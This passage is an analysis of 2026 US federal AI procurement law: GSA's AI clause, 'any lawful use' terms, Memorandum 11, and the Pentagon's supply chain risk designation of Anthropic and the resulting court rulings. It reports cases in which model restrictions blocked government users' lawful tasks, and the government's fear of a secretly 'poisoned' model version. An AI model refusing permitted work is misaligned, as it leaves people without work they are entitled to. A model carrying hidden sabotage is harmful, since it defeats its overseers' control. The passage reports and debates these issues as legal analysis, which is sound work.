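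The False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim, from a company that knowingly bills it on false terms. The falsehood has to be "material", meaning that it matters to the decision to pay. OMB has described compliance with its AI terms as "material to contract eligibility and payment", according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026), which makes materiality easier for the government to show. A contractor that falsely certifies compliance and sends twelve monthly invoices has potentially made twelve false claims. If a court treated the full price of a $2 million contract as the government's loss, damages would be $6 million before penalties.

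Mondaq gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on a frontier model, which the company uses under a click-through agreement it cannot change. Under GSA's March 2026 draft clause, the company would have had to vouch for the developer's compliance with every term. It could have asked the developer for assurances, found another model or given up the sale. A developer can easily ignore one small company's request, but if hundreds of contractors make the same request, it has to consider a whole market and may end up following federal terms without signing a federal contract.

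Flow-down puts a heavy burden on the companies between the government and the model provider, because they are responsible for a product they neither built nor control. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that an integrator may depend on its model provider even to learn of the changes and incidents that the integrator must report.

### The "unbiased AI" rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It bars agencies from buying large language models that don't follow two "unbiased AI principles". Models should be truthful when users want facts, and ideologically neutral. OMB followed with a memo, and agencies began to write the principles into contracts. In an acquisition letter, the Energy Department told contracting officers to insert an AI clause, made compliance material to award and payment, and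 warned that a breach could end the contract.

GSA's clause matters more to the civilian market because GSA buys for many agencies. The agency published a draft on 6 March 2026, a revision on 17 June and the final text on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October as a deviation, with formal rulemaking still to come. GSA planned to add it to its Schedule contracts from 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

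| | March draft | June revision | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A contractor supplies AI or uses it in the work | A language model processes government data, with some exceptions | The government is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature, and its data goes into or comes out of the model |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Contractor must "ensure" that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
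| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate clauses for four kinds of supplier | Terms flow down to subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |

The neutrality duty is hard to meet because there is no agreed test for it. The June revision would have barred contractors from introducing ideology through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. It seems convenient to regulate because officials can read it. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on such instructions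 and used the 2025 order as a case study. Some papers found that the instructions make models safer or less biased, while others found that models ignore them or become more biased. The review concluded that policies of this kind often assume prompts give stable control over behaviour, which the evidence does not consistently support. A contractor that certified a model as neutral on the strength of its system prompt would have taken a real legal risk.

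GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the objectors, and that Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The final clause dropped the list of principles and the ban on partisan judgements. Nvidia had asked that obligations "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the flow-down terms now do so, as Will (2026) shows in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Tillipman's only comment on the retreat from "unbiased AI principles" began with "Hallelujah". GSA had also adopted something close to her own test for which data to protect, so she had reason to be pleased with the clause more generally.

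The government can still put some pressure on developers. It can run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not define, and for any other factor it chooses. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who fears that officials could call content ideological as a pretext for refusing to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, sees the same danger but considers it smaller, and thinks the final text is much less open to political use than the drafts were. He is probably right about the text, but the government has less need of a neutrality clause when it can suspend a model at any time without pointing to a performance problem.

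The clause also favours American systems. The March draft banned foreign AI components. The final clause instead requires contractors to "maximize" their use of systems developed and run in the United States, and to disclose whether a model was modified to meet a foreign government's requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A developer that changed its model to comply with the EU AI Act would presumably have to report that to its American customer.

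### "Any lawful use"

"Any lawful use" is a contract standard that lets the government use a model for every legal purpose, whatever the seller's own usage policy says. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it Pentagon policy in a January 2026 memo, giving the department 180 days, until around July, to add the language to every contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". As Tillipman points out, this second instruction could apply to the model itself as well as the contract. A developer might delete a prohibition from its terms but still supply a model that refuses the request, which the Pentagon would not want either.

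GSA tried to bring the standard into civilian purchasing with the March draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its vendor's discretionary policies. GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numerical values it learns in training. Developers would therefore have had to remove filters and policy blocks around the model, but could perhaps have kept refusals built in by training. Both sides would probably have struggled to distinguish the two in a dispute, since from the outside both look like a model declining to answer. Companies on the Schedule would have had 60 days to accept the terms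 or lose their place.

The June revision removed both provisions. Pullin and colleagues report that it limited the government's licence to the work defined in the contract and to features the vendor already sells commercially. The provisions do not appear to have returned in the final clause. That clause still overrides conflicting terms of service (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026), so a vendor's usage policy applies in civilian contracts only where it does not conflict with GSA's terms.

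The national security side went the other way. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed Memorandum 11, published as the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The words "any lawful use" do not occur in it. Trump instead told defence and intelligence agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has the capability to do any of the following to an AI system on which their personnel depend:

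- prevent its use;
- disable or degrade it;
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontracted work, so a developer cannot avoid it by selling through an integrator. An agency head can waive the rule for up to a year but must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Trump also told agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors, so that losing one would disrupt them less. He also barred unlawful surveillance.

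*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026) presents quite different readings of the memorandum by two former national security officials, writing separately. Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees a government that cannot build frontier models itself and uses contracts to gain some leverage over the companies that can. Michael Horowitz, who worked on military technology at the Pentagon, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, particularly on commanders' responsibility for how they use AI. He doubts that people will trust this administration to apply the rules. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC is harsher and calls the passages on civil liberties lip service.

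### Anthropic's limits and OpenAI's terms

Anthropic wanted to bar the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, even if government lawyers considered a particular use legal. It said that its Pentagon contracts had never included either use. Hegseth refused these limits and on 27 February 2026 announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, which it said protected the same two limits.

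The terms OpenAI published let the Pentagon use its system "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The limits on weapons and surveillance refer to existing law and policy, such as the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Tillipman reads these terms as giving OpenAI no right to forbid an otherwise lawful use. However, while a company generally cannot sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, it can complain that the government broke the contract if the contract repeats the Fourth Amendment.

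OpenAI's employees and customers objected, and on 2 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted amendments on X. The new language bars the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

Tillipman questions two phrases in the amendment. "Consistent with applicable laws" could add emphasis to the ban, or it could limit the ban to surveillance that the law already forbids, in which case it adds no new prohibition. She thinks the structure of the published terms points to the narrower reading. "Intentionally" could exclude surveillance that the Pentagon did not set out to conduct. For example, an analyst might ask the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts from a large set of phone records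 and also get detailed profiles of 500 Americans. The Pentagon could say that it was looking for the dealer's network and that the profiles were incidental, while OpenAI could say that anyone would have foreseen them. The published language has no definition of "domestic surveillance" that would settle the dispute.

Anthropic's wording would have raised problems too, because someone would have had to decide when surveillance becomes "mass" and when a weapon is "fully" autonomous. The main difference is who decides. Anthropic reportedly wanted to keep the power to enforce its limits, whereas OpenAI accepted limits that the government interprets. In practice, the Pentagon would apply its own interpretation at once, and OpenAI would be arguing about it months later.

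OpenAI says it is better protected than the contract's text alone suggests. It runs the models only on its own cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the filters and monitoring software around the model), and has security-cleared staff involved. A filter can block a forbidden request before it causes harm, which no contract remedy can do. Tillipman agrees that this may be the strongest protection in the deal. But the published terms don't cover what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. On a plain reading of Memorandum 11, a company that can block lawful requests has the capability to "prevent use". If agencies apply the memorandum literally, they would have to ask OpenAI to give up the control it relied on when it signed.

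The memorandum also tests OpenAI's other main assurance, that its contract ties the Pentagon to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today" even if the government later loosens them. Tillipman finds limited support for this in the published text, which cites Directive 3000.09 with its January 2023 date. Trump ordered Hegseth to update that directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Whether OpenAI's models must still follow the 2023 version depends on contract language that the company has not released.

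### Whether a seller should set limits

The Pentagon's argument starts from accountability. Voters choose a president, who commands the armed forces through civilian and military leaders, and Congress and the courts can check them. In Memorandum 11, Trump calls this an "unbroken chain of command". Company executives are not part of it. A seller that can forbid a lawful operation has a veto over people whom the public can remove from office, while the public has no such power over the seller. Forces that rely on a model may also lose it in the middle of an operation because its maker disapproves. According to Tillipman, the *Washington Post* reported that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

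The first argument for seller limits is that they are common. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that technology companies often restrict use by country, industry or age, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. Under Part 12, commercial terms are the default because the government chose to buy on the open market. A developer also knows how its model fails, which a commander may not. Finally, the law may permit uses that nobody considered when Congress wrote it, such as having software read more records than any team of analysts could.

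The Pentagon's argument is strong against limits that the vendor can change at any time, but weaker against limits that both sides settle in advance. A contractual promise not to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons does not put Anthropic in the chain of command, because officers know the limit before they plan anything and can buy another system for that job. A filter that the vendor can change overnight is much closer to what the Pentagon fears, and Memorandum 11 is right to target that kind of control. The Pentagon could fairly object that advance limits still produce borderline cases, and that an officer facing one would have to ask the vendor or risk a breach. But careful definitions would deal with much of this problem, and the Pentagon would face borderline cases under its own directive on autonomous weapons anyway.

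Oddly, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's written limits but accepted an agreement with OpenAI that, on OpenAI's account, left the company with some technical control over how its models are used. Competition may explain why OpenAI did not insist on more. Altman told employees that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." A seller can maintain its limits only while the buyer needs that seller, and Trump's instruction to bring in several vendors makes each of them easier to replace.

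### Can contracts replace public law?

Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts, rather than contracts, should decide questions about surveillance and lethal force. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, so limits on the same kind of surveillance may differ between developers. The public takes no part in writing the contract and usually cannot read it. OpenAI's terms changed after public backlash, and its chief executive announced the changes on social media. The parties can amend the terms again just as easily. Most importantly, the government is the first to interpret the limits that are supposed to restrain it.

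The best argument for setting rules through contracts is that contracts exist now, while Congress may not pass a comprehensive AI law for years. A contract can also do some things better than a statute. It can specify technical controls for one system and change when the system does, and it gives a company with expertise and lawyers a right to complain. Contract terms can also be written in the open. GSA published its drafts, took two rounds of comments and dropped some of its worst ideas, which is more public deliberation than many laws get.

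This reply works well for rules that bind sellers. GSA's clause on data handling, incident reports and subcontractors looks a lot like regulation, and the industry had advance notice and a chance to object. But the final clause is still a deviation, which GSA can withdraw as policy, and Tillipman's criticism is strongest in defence and intelligence, where the government makes its most consequential AI purchases.

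The reply is much weaker for rules that bind the government. Nobody can comment on a classified agreement, and the only outside party with a contractual right to object is a company that wants the next contract. The government's treatment of Anthropic gave every developer a reason not to use that right. Tillipman adds that this may also hurt the government, because vendors afraid to negotiate will not warn it about bad terms. Existing law still applies to the Pentagon whatever its contracts contain, but people under secret surveillance rarely learn enough to sue.

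Nguyen defends the use of contracts as leverage and also wants Congress to set the limits. He proposes adding the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the revised weapons rules and money for independent testing to the defence and intelligence bills. A statute would bind every agency, whichever company's model it used, and a future defence secretary could not bargain it away. It would also relieve developers of policing their largest potential customer, which they are badly placed to do.

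## Exclusion: the supply chain risk designation of Anthropic

Excluding a company from government purchasing goes much further than letting its contract lapse. A company that loses a renewal can bid again the next year and can meanwhile sell to government contractors. An excluded company cannot bid, and contractors may have to remove its product from their work for the agency.

The United States usually excludes companies from federal contracts through debarment, normally for misconduct, after giving them notice and a chance to respond. A supply chain risk designation can have much the same effect with less procedure. Congress created it so that officials could remove suppliers who might plant malicious code or faulty parts in government systems. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used it against Anthropic after the company refused a contract term.

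### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts of one of Anthropic's two lawsuits in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

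In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

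Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. He treated this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policy, but a commander could reasonably dislike having to phone a supplier for permission.

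Claude's reported use in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro caused more friction. An Anthropic executive asked one of the Pentagon's software vendors about it. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about legality, ethics or Claude's competence. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

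Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies' output for national defence.

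Judge Lin counted the apparent contradiction between the two threats against the government, since invoking the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as indispensable and a designation would have treated it as too dangerous to keep. The threats are probably less inconsistent than she thought, because a military that depends on a supplier it cannot control has a reason either to take control or to get rid of the supplier. But Hegseth used both threats to seek the same contract term, which makes it harder to see the designation as a response to sabotage. He never invoked the Act, so no court had to decide whether it allows the government to remove usage limits from a company's terms.

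### The announcements and the formal letters

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk and that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

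Agencies reacted immediately. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with the company.

On Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts, Michael wrote a four-page memo assessing the risk from Anthropic while still negotiating with the company. Hegseth made his formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March in a letter dated the day before. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to apply the ban to contractors. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington.

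### Two statutes with different targets

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Congress had sent challenges under the two statutes to different courts. Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military networks. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The table compares them, using Judge Lin's account of § 3252 and the D.C. Circuit's account of § 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

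| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Who decides | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
| What the exclusion reaches | National security systems, and information technology bought for them | The agency's contracts, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
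| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings |
| Other steps | Consult officials, get a risk assessment, explain the decision to congressional committees | Give the company notice and a chance to respond, before the decision unless the matter is urgent |
| Review | Ordinary suit in a federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
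| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld, 25 September |

Both statutes are much narrower than the ban in Hegseth's post. Suppose an engineering firm uses Claude to write code for a Pentagon targeting system, to draft its own payroll letters and to plan a shopping centre. Hegseth's post barred all three uses, because the firm could not even pay Anthropic for a subscription. Section 3252 would cover the targeting code if Claude was more than incidental to the contract. Section 4713 would cover that code and code for an ordinary Pentagon supply database. It is less clear whether the statutes cover the payroll letters. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) suggests that the treatment of a contractor's administrative work will depend on the case. Neither statute covers the shopping centre plans.

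The government eventually conceded in the California case that no statute supported the ban on all commercial activity. Hegseth had not rescinded the ban by then, and Judge Lin noted that he could enforce it quietly by denying future contracts to firms that ignored it.

### Judge Lin's rulings against the § 3252 designation

On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the § 3252 designation and both February announcements. According to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could become a suspected saboteur by disagreeing with the government. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

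On sabotage, she concluded that Congress had aimed § 3252 at covert acts by hostile parties, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it runs on Pentagon systems, and cannot see what users type. This contradicted the government's warning, in Michael's memo, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change how it behaved in the middle of an operation. The company also had no technical means of enforcing its two usage limits on those systems, so the limits were purely contractual.

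The government then dropped its claim about live interference and argued instead that Anthropic could supply a "poisoned" future version of Claude. Judge Lin replied that many software vendors could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model and decides when to install it. That left only the Pentagon's lack of trust to distinguish Anthropic from other vendors.

On retaliation, she asked whether Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions, and whether the government would have acted the same way without it. She relied on several pieces of evidence:

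- Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY".
- The punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal.
- Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.
- The Pentagon had worked under the same two limits for about two years without calling them a security risk.

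The memo is the strongest evidence here because it is the government's own formal justification. The one-day gap is weaker evidence than Judge Lin suggested. Hegseth had set the 27 February deadline before Amodei's public refusal, so a designation that day would be expected even if Amodei had refused in private. But Amodei had already spoken out on surveillance and autonomous weapons in a January essay and a *New York Times* interview on 12 February, and Judge Lin noted that Hegseth first threatened a designation after the dispute had reached the press.

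The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that it would not have kept negotiating if the company's speech had been the problem. Judge Lin concluded that officials were pursuing a deal in private while making a public example of the company. She also cited a filing in which the government wrote that it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the term, and the government could hardly attribute it to Anthropic's refusal.

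Judge Lin found that Hegseth had offered only boilerplate about less intrusive measures. He had written that none were reasonably available, but nothing in the record discussed any, and his notices to congressional committees left out the explanation that § 3252 requires. The Pentagon could instead have stopped buying Claude, with Anthropic's help. Its own rules also called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, not from Michael.

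Judge Lin granted Anthropic only part of what it sought. She rejected its claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company lawfully and buy from someone else. The government may choose its suppliers, but in her view it went from dropping a supplier to excluding one when it tried to control whom its contractors dealt with.

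### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the § 4713 designation

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The court upheld the designation on 25 September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

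The majority did not need to find sabotage because Katsas gave "manipulate" its ordinary meaning. Anthropic had argued that "otherwise manipulate" means hostile manipulation because it comes at the end of a list of hostile acts. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude functions by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. He called this a "certainty" rather than merely a risk, but added that the company probably acts with "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). On his reading, motive does not matter under § 4713 because Congress wrote "any person" and not "an adversary". He used the same contrast to explain why his ruling could stand alongside Judge Lin's.

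The government had also dropped its claim about live interference in this case, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates. It noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. Judge Lin had given little weight to one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Katsas thought the disagreement over the overseas operation gave the Pentagon a further reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed.

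The majority accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech and that the designation harmed the company. It found "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation, because Hegseth had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the judges also treated Anthropic's disagreement with the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy as relevant to the risk. This is hard to reconcile with the finding on speech, since it makes a company's opinions part of the case for excluding it.

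The majority gave little attention to Anthropic's argument about less intrusive measures and deferred to Hegseth's finding that immediate designation was the only reasonable option. It also excused the lack of advance notice because the Iran war had begun within days of the dispute and Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards.

Henderson thought the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Republican presidents appointed all three judges, so the split was not along party lines.

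### How far the statutes explain the opposite results

The difference in wording can explain why the courts disagreed about sabotage. A company can manipulate its own product without being an adversary, so both rulings on that point could be right.

Even so, Henderson's reading of § 4713 seems better. Every supplier shapes how its product works, and every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that is manipulation, Hegseth could have designated OpenAI, which kept control of its own filters. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's lawyers ask whether a cloud provider that cuts off customers who don't pay would count as a risk too. The requirement that an exclusion be necessary should rule out such cases, but it won't if judges accept the agency's word for it. Kevin Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Lawfare, 2026) makes a related criticism, pointing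 out that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words describe different threats.

The majority makes a good practical argument that a soldier whose software refuses an order is in the same trouble whether or not the programmer meant well. However, the Pentagon can plan around an open restriction but not a hidden one, which is a good reason for Congress to reserve an exceptional power for hidden threats.

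Both statutes require the same finding on less intrusive measures in nearly the same words, and Hegseth made the two findings on the same day, so the statutes do not explain the disagreement. The government's best argument is that ending its own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed Claude, which also reached the Pentagon inside other companies' products. Judge Lin answered that ordinary debarment rules also cover subcontractors, but the rule she cited exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items, which might include some versions of Claude. A more convincing alternative is that the Pentagon could have written a ban on Claude into the contracts where it mattered. Hegseth may have had good reasons for not doing so, but the record doesn't contain them.

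The courts also disagreed on retaliation, although both were applying the same Constitution to the same dispute. They drew different inferences from the same conduct, partly because the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon much more benefit of the doubt in wartime. The rulings are hard to reconcile by treating the February posts as retaliation and the § 4713 exclusion as an ordinary response to a failed negotiation, because Judge Lin also found the formal § 3252 designation retaliatory, and Hegseth made both designations on the same day.

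The government's account of the risk also fits § 4713 better. If the danger was the contract term, a signature would have removed it, so it made sense for Michael to keep negotiating. But openly refusing a term is very different from the subversion that § 3252 requires. Section 3252 would cover a secretly poisoned model, but a signature would not have removed that danger. Michael's email of 4 March therefore badly damaged the government's case in California and did much less harm to its case in Washington.

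### The rehearing request

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Such requests usually fail, but lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent, the conflict with California and the novelty of the issues. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Clearinghouse's docket. The Pentagon has shown no sign of changing its mind. In early June it refused Anthropic's request for reconsideration, the legal news service MLex reported.

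In California, Judge Lin made her injunction permanent, and the government had taken no further action there by 12 October, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The article advises contractors to treat the § 4713 exclusion as in force despite the California ruling. Federal clauses in some contracts may require the contractor to identify where it uses Anthropic's products for government work, report that use, and stop it if the Pentagon tells it to.

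Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute thinks this is right. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer repeats the Pentagon's objection to "a private veto over lawful operations". That objection is a reason to remove Claude from military systems, but it doesn't justify Hegseth's attempt to stop a contractor from using Claude to plan a shopping centre.

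### What exclusion cost Anthropic

The Pentagon could not have put much pressure on Anthropic by taking away the agreement, which was worth at most about 0.15% of the company's revenue. The agreement's $200 million ceiling, spread evenly over two years, comes to $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing.

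The pressure came from other companies' fear of losing their own government work. For example, a contractor might earn $50 million a year in profit from the Pentagon and stand to lose $1 million by switching from Claude to a rival model. It should switch if it sees more than a 2% chance that keeping Claude would lose it the Pentagon's business. This holds even if the contractor thinks the ban is illegal, and it may not wait for a court to decide.

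Judge Lin's order contains evidence that some companies did think this way. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a non-military agency covered by Trump's order. Law firms advised clients to re-examine their relationships with Anthropic. Trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray".

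Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, if the courts let them stand, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of the lost agreement. Anthropic made these forecasts to persuade Judge Lin to block the measures, and her injunction then largely prevented the predicted harm. The government offered no estimate of its own. It pointed to news of Anthropic's growth in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because she had already blocked most of the measures by then.

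By Fortune's figures, Anthropic's revenue rose about 144% in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the designation, and a further 47% in the third. Several other things happened at the same time, so this growth does not show that exclusion does little harm to a popular developer.

- Judge Lin's injunction removed the broadest measures on 26 March. The second quarter therefore shows how Anthropic did under the § 4713 designation alone.
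- The dispute was good publicity, and the surge in public use of Claude that followed it probably brought in revenue.
- Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and demand for AI was rising across the economy.
- Officials kept working with the company. News reports in the court record had the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA starting to use Mythos around April.
- In June the Commerce Department's export controls took two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days, which would have reduced revenue for reasons that had nothing to do with the designation.

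A real loss could also be hard to see in revenue figures this large. If contractors' caution cost Anthropic $1 billion a year, the loss would be $250 million a quarter, or about 1.5% of revenue in the third quarter, when the company grew by 47%. The slowdown in growth from 144% to 47% is also weak evidence of harm, because growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger.

The third quarter also ended five days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, so its figures show almost nothing about how contractors responded. Comparing Anthropic's sales to defence contractors before and after 25 September with a rival's sales to the same firms would be a much better measure than Anthropic's total revenue.

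## Export controls: limiting who may use a model

After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the company could still sell Claude to private customers, and contractors could use it for work unconnected with the military. An export control can restrict those customers too, as the June 2026 control on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models did.

### How an export licence works

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, controls exports of "dual-use" products, which are civilian products that also have military uses. It does this under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, through the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter has to check whether the regulations cover its product, where the product is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. If it needs a licence, it applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. If BIS intends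 to refuse, *§ 750.6 Denial of license applications* requires it to write to the applicant within five days of deciding. The letter must give the legal basis, the reasons as far as national security allows, and any changes that would make BIS reconsider.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. Suppose an engineer from India becomes a Canadian citizen and then moves to San Francisco on a work visa. If her employer shows her controlled source code, that counts as exporting the code to Canada.

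BIS can also send a single company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular product, customer or use. The letter is confidential and takes effect at once, without a proposed rule or public comments. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters don't need sign-off from other departments either, according to S&P Global (2026). BIS has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. They often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The speed is useful when officials learn that a buyer works for a weapons programme just before a shipment is due to leave, but other companies can't read the letter to find out what the government objects to.

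### Eighteen days in June

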